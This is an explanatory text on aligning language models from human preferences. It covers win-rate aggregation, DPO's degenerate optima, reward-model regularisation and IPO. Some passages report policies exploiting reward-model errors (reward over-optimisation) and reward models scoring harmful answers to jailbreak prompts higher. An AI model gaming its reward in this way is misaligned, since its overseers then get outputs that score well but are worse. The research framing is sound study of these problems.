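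When all raters want the same thing and differ only by random error, ranking responses by win rate is usually harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the errors are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. When raters want different things, the two rankings can differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in this group and lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 0.2·10 − 0.8·1 = 1.2, but answers that include it win only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave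 it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing fact, here a user's income, hidden context.

The paper also shows that a response's average win rate equals its average percentile, which is the share of responses that a rater likes less, averaged over raters. Two raters who rank the responses in the same way therefore have the same influence, however strongly each of them cares. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants from aggregation. Average utility protects a minority with a great deal at stake, but it also gives more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which the paper acknowledges could be dangerous. It also requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Even if average utility is the goal, no deterministic algorithm can always recover its ordering of responses from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

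The win rate also gives raters a reason to misreport. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and sees B as A's main rival, can claim to prefer C to B. This lowers B's win rate and helps A.

In 2023, Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels reflect helpfulness and half reflect harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The team attributes this to Borda-style aggregation, though almost any way of blending the two sets of labels would give a figure in between. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by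 the low end of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much average utility can disagreement cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the loss. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing y over y' with probability σ( κ·(u(y) − u(y')) ). The larger κ is, the more consistently raters choose the response they prefer. (The paper's symbol for κ is β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty here.) The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it returns, in the worst case over all populations.

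Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater provides a single comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is 2.5 for κ = 5. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority gives one response a utility of 1 and the majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, and the comparisons contain no trace of which response is special. Without a KL constraint, ranking by win rate has a distortion of at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 for κ = 5.

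The KL constraint makes the worst case for DPO and the pipeline much worse. Their distortion can then grow exponentially with κ. It can exceed any limit if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. The paper's construction for the exponential case works like this for κ = 5, with a minority of 3%:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
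| Majority (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Suppose C is 150 times as common in the comparisons as A or B, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The KL constraint then keeps C rare, so the policy can only produce mostly A or B. Raters prefer A to B 71% of the time, but almost all the data compare A or B with C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, because of the minority, and A wins 3.2%, so B gets the higher fitted reward. If the constraint allows the policy to move entirely to A or B, it moves to B and achieves an average utility of 0.03, although 0.194 was available.

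This is a worst case, constructed using a large mismatch between μ and πref, and the paper does not determine how bad the distortion can get when the two are the same. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a policy that no other policy within the KL constraint beats on average. It reaches the lower bound with or without the constraint.

Changing Ψ doesn't remove the unavoidable part of the loss, because ΨPO applies Ψ to a preference probability that already pools all raters. Averaging the log-odds of each rater separately would give κ times the difference in average utility, which is the quantity needed, but each rater would have to compare the same pair many times. With at least two comparisons per rater, a method could in principle look for patterns in each person's choices, but DPO and the pipeline discard the raters' identities, so the lower bound still applies to both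 methods.

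## Why does DPO overfit when preferences are deterministic?

If every rater prefers one response to another, the preference probability is 1 and its log-odds are infinite. No finite margin then minimises the DPO loss, and the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however large β is. Real raters rarely agree completely, but a dataset with only one label per pair looks the same as if they did.

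### Two responses and one certain preference

Suppose there are only two responses, y1 and y2, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The margin is then h = log( π(y1)/π(y2) ). At DPO's optimum, β·h equals the log-odds of the preference, so

π(y1) = σ( log( p/(1−p) ) / β ), where p = p(y1 ≻ y2).

| p | Log-odds | π(y1) at β = 1 | π(y1) at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.535 |
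| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.613 |
| 0.999999 | 13.816 | 0.999999 | 0.799 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

At β = 10, the policy gives y1 a probability of only 0.8 even when one rater in a million prefers y2. When nobody prefers y2, the probability jumps to 1, because the reward gap between the two responses becomes infinite and dividing it by 10 leaves it infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this case to show that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic and has no effect once they are fully deterministic.

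The penalty fails because it has a maximum, so an unbounded reward can exceed it. A policy that always produces y1 has a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69 from the reference, which gives a penalty of 6.9 at β = 10. In general, the penalty for moving all the probability to a response y is β·log(1/πref(y)). This can be large for a long response, but an infinite reward still outweighs it.

When preferences are strong but not unanimous, a developer can compensate by raising β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds a noise scale s to the Bradley–Terry model, so that p = σ( (r(y1) − r(y2))/s ), and shows that DPO's β should be the intended KL strength divided by s. With a reward gap of 1, s = 1 gives p = 0.73 and s = 0.1 gives p = 0.99995. Raising β from 1 to 10 when s = 0.1 keeps the optimal π(y1) at 0.73. As raters become perfectly consistent, s goes to zero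 and the required β goes to infinity. If all the labels agree, the data also give no finite estimate of the required β.

### Few labels look like certainty

The same thing happens when the preference is deterministic only in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with only a few labels, where the true probability of preferring y to y' is 0.8. If all the labels favour y, the estimated probability is 1 and the optimal policy for that estimate never produces y'. The table shows how often all the labels for a pair agree.

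| Labels per pair | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True p = 0.8 | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| True p = 0.95 | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

At p = 0.95, it takes 90 labels per pair to bring the chance that they all agree below 1%. With the usual single label, DPO's exact optimum always assigns zero probability to one of the two responses. At p = 0.8, for one pair in five, that is the response most raters prefer.

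### Logistic regression on separable data

Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) write DPO as a logistic regression in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Each preference pair is a row of data with +1 in the column for yw, −1 in the column for yl and 0 elsewhere. The weights are the values of log π(y) − log πref(y), so each row's weighted sum is the pair's margin.

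Data are separable if some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. At β = 1, the loss is 0.127 for a margin of 2, 0.018 for a margin of 4 and 0.0003 for a margin of 8. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the cause of DPO's failure on deterministic preferences.

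Data can be inseparable even when every pair has a deterministic label. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of weights can rank all three pairs correctly, so the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. When each response has its own weight, such a minimum exists only if every recorded win belongs to a cycle, the shortest being two contrary labels on the same pair. But in most language-model datasets each response appears in a single pair with a single label, so there are no cycles.

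Contradictory labels keep the margin finite, but they don't determine the probability of responses that were never compared, as in the earlier three-response example. The policy can therefore still shift probability to responses that nobody has judged.

### Fisch and colleagues' degenerate minimisers

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every preference pair, for any β above zero. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response.

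If the reference policy also gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the minimisers are exactly the policies that give every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response positive probability. Strictly speaking, these policies are limits that training approaches. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so a minimiser can put nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset.

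For example, suppose the reference policy gives yw a probability of 0.01 and yl a probability of 0.04. Compare two trained policies at β = 1:

| Policy | π(yw) | π(yl) | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.9 | 10⁻³ | 0.099 | 8.2 | 0.0003 |
| Degenerate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.999999 | 15.2 | 0.0000003 |

The degenerate policy almost never produces the answer that the rater preferred, yet its loss is about a thousand times lower.

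The theorem also covers pairs on which raters disagree, as long as the dataset has only one label for each pair. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) extends the proof to disjoint pairs whose true preferences are not deterministic. The margins still diverge because, without a contrary label, the loss does not reflect the disagreement.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simplistic, but argue that it resembles practice. Datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair, and a policy may have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. They also say that β can slow convergence to the degenerate solution but cannot prevent it.

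How much β slows it depends on its size. Return to the two responses with an even reference policy, and suppose gradient descent adjusts the margin directly with a step size of 0.01. Raising π(y1) from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 10,000 steps at β = 1 and about 10²⁰ steps at β = 10, because the gradient, β·σ(−β·h), becomes tiny long before the policy gets there. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the number is again about 10,000. So a very large β can prevent the degenerate outcome in practice even though the optimum is unchanged, while the values that developers often use provide little such protection. (Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates for shrinking gradients, so the real contrast would be smaller.)

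### Does a reward model protect the pipeline?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward-model pipeline suffers less from this problem. The reason isn't obvious, because the reward model minimises the same logistic loss as DPO, so its optimal reward gaps on separable data are infinite too. Tang and colleagues' first theorem shows, for a whole family of losses, that the policy that minimises a direct loss is the best KL-regularised policy for a reward that minimises the matching reward-model loss. Training an unregularised reward model to convergence and optimising the policy exactly would therefore produce the same degenerate policies as DPO.

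Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer is that reward models never get that far. In practice they underfit: their reward gaps stay finite, partly because developers regularise them. For example, suppose a developer adds a penalty of 0.005·R² to the reward model's loss, where R is the reward gap for a pair whose labels all agree. The total loss is

−log σ(R) + 0.005·R²,

which has its minimum at R = 3.36. The reward model therefore predicts a preference probability of 0.97 instead of 1. With an even reference policy, the second stage then gives the preferred response a probability of σ(3.36/β), which is 0.97 at β = 1 and 0.58 at β = 10. The KL penalty works again because the reward it has to outweigh is finite.

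This protection comes from the penalty on the reward gap, not from the separate reward model. If the developer penalised DPO's implicit reward gap β·h in the same way, the optimum would be β·h = 3.36 and the policy would be the same. A separate model does make regularisation convenient, since the developer can choose its size, training time and penalties without changing the policy. In their theoretical analysis of a DPO-like method, Barla and colleagues limit the implicit reward gap directly. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and consider only policies whose gaps are at most twice that maximum.

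Fisch and colleagues note that any reward model with finite outputs prevents probabilities of exactly zero. But a finite reward gap can still be too large relative to β. At β = 1, a gap of 30 reduces the odds of the rejected response by a factor of about 10¹³, which in practice rules it out.

In the pipeline, unlike in DPO, the policy can also exploit errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against the second model and scored the result with the first. Too much optimisation can lower the gold-standard score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports experiments in which PPO did worse than DPO for this reason, and distinguishes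 this problem from DPO's tendency to overfit its training pairs. A developer who switches to the pipeline to avoid overfitting may therefore get reward exploitation instead.

### Early stopping

Training approaches the degenerate optimum only gradually, so developers can limit the overfitting by stopping early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention. Nearly all real training runs do stop before reaching that optimum, but it is hard to know when to stop.

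The usual approach is to stop training when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise. Barla and colleagues consider this unreliable for DPO, because the loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of the responses that the model generates. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that a training step may improve the ranking of two responses in the dataset while moving probability to bad responses outside it. The DPO loss then falls, but so does the policy's win rate, the share of comparisons that it wins. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate across their DPO runs with language models. A developer who wants to stop at the right time therefore has to generate responses during training and have someone judge them, which gives up part of DPO's simplicity.

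### Shared parameters

A language model does not have a separate parameter for each response, so the second of Fisch and colleagues' assumptions is false for real systems. Sharing parameters can reduce overfitting because it lets the model pool evidence from similar pairs. Suppose a thousand pairs each contain a short answer and a long one, every pair has one label, and raters prefer the short answer 80% of the time. If the model could only adjust its overall tendency to write short answers, the 200 contrary labels would keep it from increasing that tendency too far, just as repeated labels on a single pair would. This protection is weaker if the model can also memorise details specific to each pair, and larger models generally have more capacity to do so.

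Shared parameters can also do harm. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which gives each word a single weight and ignores word order. If the preferred response is "the capital is Paris" and the rejected response is "the capital is Rome", DPO raises the weight of "Paris", lowers that of "Rome" and leaves the other weights unchanged. As "Paris" becomes more likely at every position, the policy drifts towards "Paris Paris Paris Paris", and the preferred response eventually becomes less likely too.

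The policy degenerates faster when the two responses are similar. Fisch and colleagues conclude that no single stopping time suits every pair, because by the time a policy has learned from pairs with very different responses, it may already have degenerated on pairs with similar ones. A bag-of-words policy is far cruder than a language model, so the example shows only that shared parameters do not always prevent degeneration.

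### Are real preferences deterministic?

Tang and colleagues reply that preferences between responses are "almost never deterministic" in practice, and that losses such as DPO's are therefore reasonably well behaved. Disagreement rates in preference datasets confirm that they are right about raters. But their reply does not fully address the finite-data problem, because the policy is trained on recorded labels, and a single label cannot record disagreement between raters.

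Their experiments support their view better than the remark does. They trained policies on a summarisation dataset with six losses, including DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The best results were similar across losses and occurred at similar KL divergences, although each loss needed its own value of β. Losses with a finite optimum did not reach clearly better results, as they should have if infinite margins were the main practical problem.

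### Over-optimisation in language models

Rafailov and colleagues ran the most detailed early experiments in 2024, though these are now mainly of historical interest because of the models they used. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon's dataset of Reddit summary comparisons. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

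All three methods over-optimised. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data) and got worse from there. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. The results fit a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for the pipeline,

win rate ≈ d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ πref),

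where a and b are fitted constants. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the evidence favours a hump rather than this particular formula.

The early decline is hard to explain by infinite margins alone. During the first epoch, a model trains on each pair at most once, so it cannot have raised a pair's margin by training on it repeatedly. IPO also over-optimised, even though its loss has a finite optimum for every pair, but less than DPO and hardly at all in the largest model. Part of that advantage may reflect the choice of β, since the same β keeps an IPO policy closer to the reference than a DPO policy, as Tang and colleagues also found.

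Rafailov and colleagues instead emphasise that the preference pairs determine little about the rest of the policy. They tested this in a small artificial task with a single preference pair, where a policy builds a sequence by choosing one of three actions at each step. They first fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO and SLiC separately. With all three methods, both sequences in the dataset became less likely and the policy gave substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset. A finite optimal margin evidently doesn't prevent this.

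Later work still finds over-optimisation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that direct losses measure departures from the reference policy only on stored responses, which become less relevant as the policy produces different ones. They gave more weight to pairs whose responses had become more likely under the policy than under the reference, and report that this reduced over-optimisation, especially when regularisation was weak. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with β between 0.01 and 0.5. The best result from its own method, which adjusts the KL penalty, was better than DPO's result at every setting tested.

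In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own method, which keeps the logistic function but replaces the KL penalty with a different one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) on the Reddit comparisons for four epochs, with GPT-4 as the judge. They report that their method was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO. Both methods used the same pairs, so the difference cannot be due to the data alone.

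## How does identity preference optimisation (IPO) keep the regularisation working?

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is the ΨPO objective with Ψ(p) = p. A response's score is then its average win rate, which cannot exceed 1, so a large enough KL penalty always outweighs it. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls each pair's margin to 1/(2β) and no further. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in the same paper as ΨPO, to remedy DPO's behaviour on deterministic preferences.

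### A score with a ceiling

With the identity as Ψ, the score of a response and the best policy are

g(y) = E[ p(y ≻ y') ], with y' drawn from μ,

π*(y) ∝ πref(y)·exp( g(y)/β ).

Because g(y) lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(g(y)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does the normalising sum. The ratio π*(y)/πref(y) therefore stays between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), whatever the raters prefer. At β = 1, no response can be more than 2.72 times as likely as under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times.

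In the earlier case of two responses, with πref and μ both uniform, suppose that every rater prefers y1. Half the time y1 is compared with itself, which counts as 0.5, and half the time with y2, which counts as 1, so g(y1) = 3/4 and g(y2) = 1/4. The best policy then gives y1 a probability of σ(0.5/β). If raters instead prefer y1 to y2 with probability p, it is σ((p − 0.5)/β).

| Preference | Method | π(y1) at β = 0.1 | π(y1) at β = 1 | π(y1) at β = 10 |
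|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | DPO | 0.999999 | 0.80 | 0.535 |
| p = 0.8 | IPO | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| p = 1 | DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 1 | IPO | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

Under IPO, β still controls how far the policy moves, even at p = 1. However, IPO barely distinguishes strong preferences from unanimous ones. At β = 1, going from p = 0.99 to p = 1 raises π(y1) only from 0.620 to 0.622. This is a poor response if the one rater in a hundred who objects has spotted a serious error.

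### From the best policy to a squared loss

A developer could optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, using the average win rate as the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reinforcement learning and the cost of estimating the win rates. Like DPO's inventors, they start from the closed form, which fixes the best policy's margin h* between any two responses:

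h*(y, y') = ( g(y) − g(y') )/β,

There is one such equation for every pair. DPO would now insert the margin into the Bradley–Terry model. IPO instead measures how badly a policy violates the equations:

L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y') − ( g(y) − g(y') )/β )² ], with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

This loss is zero at π* and can't be negative, so π* minimises it. But g is unknown, and estimating it for even one response would take many comparisons against different alternative responses. A typical dataset has only one comparison per response.

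### One label in place of two win rates

Proposition 3 of the paper gets round this. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers y to y' and 0 otherwise. Then the loss

E[ ( h(y, y') − I/β )² ]

differs from L(π) only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

This is less obvious than it looks, because I is not an estimate of g(y) − g(y') for the pair in question. If two responses are equally good, I averages 0.5, while the difference between their win rates is 0. The two losses agree only after averaging over pairs. To see why, write u(y) = log( π(y)/πref(y) ), so that h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), and expand both squares. The h² terms are identical and the terms without h don't involve the policy, which leaves the cross terms. With labels, the cross term is

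E[ h·I ] = E[ u(y)·g(y) ] − E[ u(y')·(1 − g(y')) ] = E[ u(y)·(2g(y) − 1) ].

The first step averages I over the opponents of y, which gives g(y), and over the opponents of y', which gives the chance that y' loses. With the true win rates, the cross term is

E[ h·( g(y) − g(y') ) ] = 2·E[ u(y)·g(y) ] − 2·E[ u(y) ]·E[ g(y) ] = E[ u(y)·(2g(y) − 1) ],

because every comparison has one winner and the average of g over μ is therefore 1/2. The cross terms match.

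Both calculations require y and y' to be independent draws from the same μ. Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's breaks this condition, so the labels can no longer substitute for average win rates.

The trick also works only for the identity, because the expected score from a single label, Ψ(0) + p·( Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) ), is linear in p whatever the shape of Ψ. Using another bounded Ψ in this loss would be the same as training IPO with β divided by Ψ(1) − Ψ(0). For example, the clipped log-odds from the earlier table run from −2.94 to 2.94, so they would give IPO with β/5.89. The plain log-odds would give infinite targets.

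The last step uses each label twice. A recorded preference for yw over yl is an observation of (yw, yl) with I = 1 and also of (yl, yw) with I = 0. The first pulls the margin towards 1/β and the second pulls it towards 0. Their average is

½·(h − 1/β)² + ½·h² = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²),

and dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ].

Using both orders gives a less noisy estimate than using one, and it explains the factor of 2 in the target.

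Sources write the IPO loss differently, so it helps to check the formula before copying a value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by β in the 2024 conference version but not in their 2023 preprint. Both versions have the same minimiser, but at β = 0.01 the initial gradient is a hundred times larger in the preprint's version. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, writes the loss as (βh − 1)². This puts the target at 1/β, so the survey's β has to be twice as large to give the same target as theirs.

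### What the loss does to a margin

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, which the policy reaches when the odds of yw against yl have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The gradient is proportional to the distance from the target, so it shrinks as the margin approaches 5 and reverses if the margin overshoots. DPO's weight at a margin of 5 is still 0.38, and its gradient never reverses.

If raters label the same pair many times and a share p of them prefer yw, the two methods settle at different margins:

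| Share preferring yw | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO: β·h = p − 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| DPO: β·h = log-odds of p | 0.405 | 1.386 | 4.595 | Infinite |

At the same β, DPO moves the margin about four times as far as IPO when preferences are close to evenly split, and the factor is larger when they are lopsided. Comparing the two methods at equal β therefore means comparing them at different strengths of regularisation.

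IPO doesn't recover information that the labels lack. If each pair has a single label, IPO sets the same target for a pair on which 51% of raters prefer yw as for one on which all of them do. At p = 0.8, one pair in five gets a label that contradicts the majority, and IPO trains towards that label. But at β = 1 this shifts the policy's odds in the wrong direction by a factor of only 1.65, whereas DPO's optimum would give the majority's choice zero probability.

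When a response appears in several comparisons, the target margins may be incompatible. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each once, and β = 1. Every pair has a target margin of 0.5, but the margin of A over C is the sum of the other two, so all three cannot be 0.5. The least-squares compromise is a margin of 1/3 for A over B, 1/3 for B over C and 2/3 for A over C. These margins equal the differences between the average win rates, which are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 for A, B and C if each response also draws with itself. With a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230, while DPO's optimum gives all the probability to A.

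### The original experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which the policy chooses one response from a fixed list without a prompt. They did not train a language model. For the small problems, the policy was a softmax over three numbers, one per response. They trained it with the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

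The first dataset was the total order just described. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. The theory predicts this, but the experiment shows that DPO approaches its degenerate optimum within an ordinary training run.

The second dataset was meant to show the opposite problem, a response that never wins. The paper argues that this is more common in real data because, with many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear once and lose. It reports that DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on β.

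The printed dataset cannot produce this result, because its two comparisons, "A beats B" and "B beats A", do not include C. Neither loss depends on C's number, so C's probability should stay near its initial one third. The preprint and the conference version print the same two comparisons, so the error did not arise in late typesetting. The claim itself is sound. With one added comparison in which B beats C, DPO's optimum has π(C) = 0, while IPO's has π(C) = 0.233 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1.

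The appendix describes a larger test with 1,000 responses and raters who are indifferent between all of them. The reference policy is uniform, so training should leave it unchanged. In 1,000 random comparisons, each response appears twice on average, and about 230 appear but never win, purely by chance. DPO pushed the probabilities of some of these down to about e^(−57) and concentrated probability on a few responses that had won by chance. Raising β did little to prevent this. IPO also failed to recover the uniform policy at low β, but it came close at high β.

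In a variant with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did. This advantage is hard to interpret because the correct policy is the reference policy, so the method that moves less from it will do better, and one that ignored the labels would get a perfect result. At the same β, IPO moves at most a quarter as far as DPO. A fairer test would have used preferences that the policy needed to learn and tuned β separately for each method.

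The conference version adds the four-response example discussed earlier, but the preferences printed for it don't support the reported difference between DPO and IPO. With uniform sampling and β = 0.1, DPO's exact optimum would make the fourth response, which IPO favours, about 5,000 times as likely as the first.

### When is there only one optimum?

If μ and πref have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses, then by Theorem 2 of the paper L(π) has only one local minimum among policies with that support. This minimum is π*, and it is also the global minimum.

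The proof writes the policy as a softmax with one number s(y), called a logit, per response. A margin is a difference between two logits minus a constant, so the squared loss is a quadratic function of the logits, with the leading term

Σ μ(y)·μ(y')·( s(y) − s(y') )²,

summed over all pairs. This bowl is flat in only one direction, which is to add the same number to every logit. That leaves the softmax unchanged, so all the points along the flat direction are the same policy. In a neural network the logits depend on shared parameters in a complicated way, and the loss is no longer a bowl in those parameters.

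The condition on the support fails in the earlier example, where raters compare only the first two of three responses. If all raters prefer the first, then at β = 1 any policy with π(y1)/π(y2) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 minimises the loss. The policy (0.62, 0.38, 0) has this ratio, but so does (0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99), which nearly always gives the response that no rater has seen.

The requirement is stricter still with a finite dataset. If each response is a point and each recorded comparison is a line between two points, the minimiser is unique only when the lines connect all the responses, directly or through other responses. Otherwise, the policy can shift probability between unconnected groups without changing the loss. A typical preference dataset for a language model has only one comparison per prompt, between two of a vast number of possible responses. Theorem 2 describes what IPO would do with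 unlimited comparisons of every response the reference policy can produce, which is far more data than real training uses.

### A bound on a ratio

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that the IPO loss keeps π(yw)/π(yl) close to πref(yw)/πref(yl) but doesn't keep π(y) close to πref(y). Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves their ratio, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Since real data "almost always" contain too few constraints to determine a unique optimal policy, they conclude that the KL regularisation fails for IPO as it does for DPO.

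For example, suppose πref gives yw a probability of 0.01 and yl a probability of 0.04, and β = 1. Both of these policies have an IPO loss of zero on the pair:

| Policy | π(yw) | π(yl) | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 0.0165 | 0.04 | 0.9435 |
| Both scaled down | 0.0000165 | 0.00004 | 0.99994 |

Both also still give yl the higher probability, because the target does not depend on how the reference policy ranked the pair. Nor does the loss depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability, which could all go to one nonsensical string.

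The objection is correct about the loss that developers train with, but it doesn't apply to the ΨPO objective, whose KL term covers every response and whose exact solution stays within the limits of e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The problem arises when the objective is turned into a loss on a few stored pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw an instance of this in an artificial task, where IPO made both recorded sequences less likely. IPO therefore prevents the infinite margin but still leaves probability outside the data unconstrained.

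Jiang and colleagues propose to regularise the probabilities themselves by rewarding the policy for giving high likelihood to the examples on which πref was fine-tuned. They avoid a true KL penalty because it requires fresh samples from the current policy, which offline training is supposed to avoid. A policy that moves its probability to nonsense must take it away from the fine-tuning examples, which raises the loss. Their method no longer needs πref in memory, but it needs the data used to fine-tune πref, which someone who starts from a published model may not have.

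### IPO on language models

One early comparison on language models still affects how people use IPO, although the early evidence is mainly of historical interest. In early 2024 a team at Hugging Face, which develops the widely used training library TRL, compared DPO, IPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral and Zephyr-Beta, with values of β from 0.01 to 0.9. Leon Ericsson summarised the first results on his blog. On Zephyr, small values of β worked best. DPO was strongest at those values, while KTO did best over the whole range. On OpenHermes, DPO did best, followed by KTO and then IPO.

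The IPO results depended on how the code combined the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. TRL had summed them, and after consulting the IPO team, Hugging Face changed the library to average them. In the repeated runs, IPO did about as well as DPO and better than KTO.

For responses of equal length, averaging over tokens instead of summing is the same as dividing β by the length. If both responses have 100 tokens, this weakens the regularisation a hundredfold. At β = 0.1, IPO with sums stops when the total margin reaches 5 (0.05 per token), while IPO with averages stops when it reaches 500 (5 per token). The summed runs at β = 0.9 had a target of only 0.56 for the whole response and can hardly have moved from the starting model, which may partly explain why IPO first looked poor.

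Averaging also departs from the derivation, in which π(y) is the probability of the whole response and its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The averaged loss is IPO for a different distribution, where each response's probability is raised to the power 1/length and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The theory then applies to that distribution, not the one the model samples from. Researchers have not settled on one version. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) defines IPO with the target 1/(2β) and no length normalisation. Two papers that report results for "IPO" may therefore have trained with very different losses, and a β that works in one codebase can be useless in another.

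More recent results give little reason to prefer IPO to DPO. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (ICLR 2025) reports length-controlled win rates (corrected for judges' preference for long answers) of 18.2% for DPO, 14.4% for IPO and 14.2% for KTO. A gap of this size could come from the choice of β, since Tang and colleagues found that losses with very different shapes reached similar quality once each had its own β. *ConfPO* (2025) lists IPO among many variants that fail to show a consistent advantage over DPO, and names SimPO, which drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over length, as an exception. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* concludes that the exact loss matters less than whether a method compares pairs of responses or scores them singly. IPO and DPO both compare pairs, so by that finding they should perform similarly.

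Some practitioners are more positive about IPO. In a blog post, Tri Nguyen (2025) recalls being put off by the derivation, which he found ad hoc, and by the lack of language-model experiments. It then bothered him that IPO worked well in his own experience and in other people's papers. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with Hugging Face's corrected runs.

Direct evidence from current models is scarce, partly because researchers now use other baselines. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, including DPO, KTO, SimPO and PPO, but not IPO.

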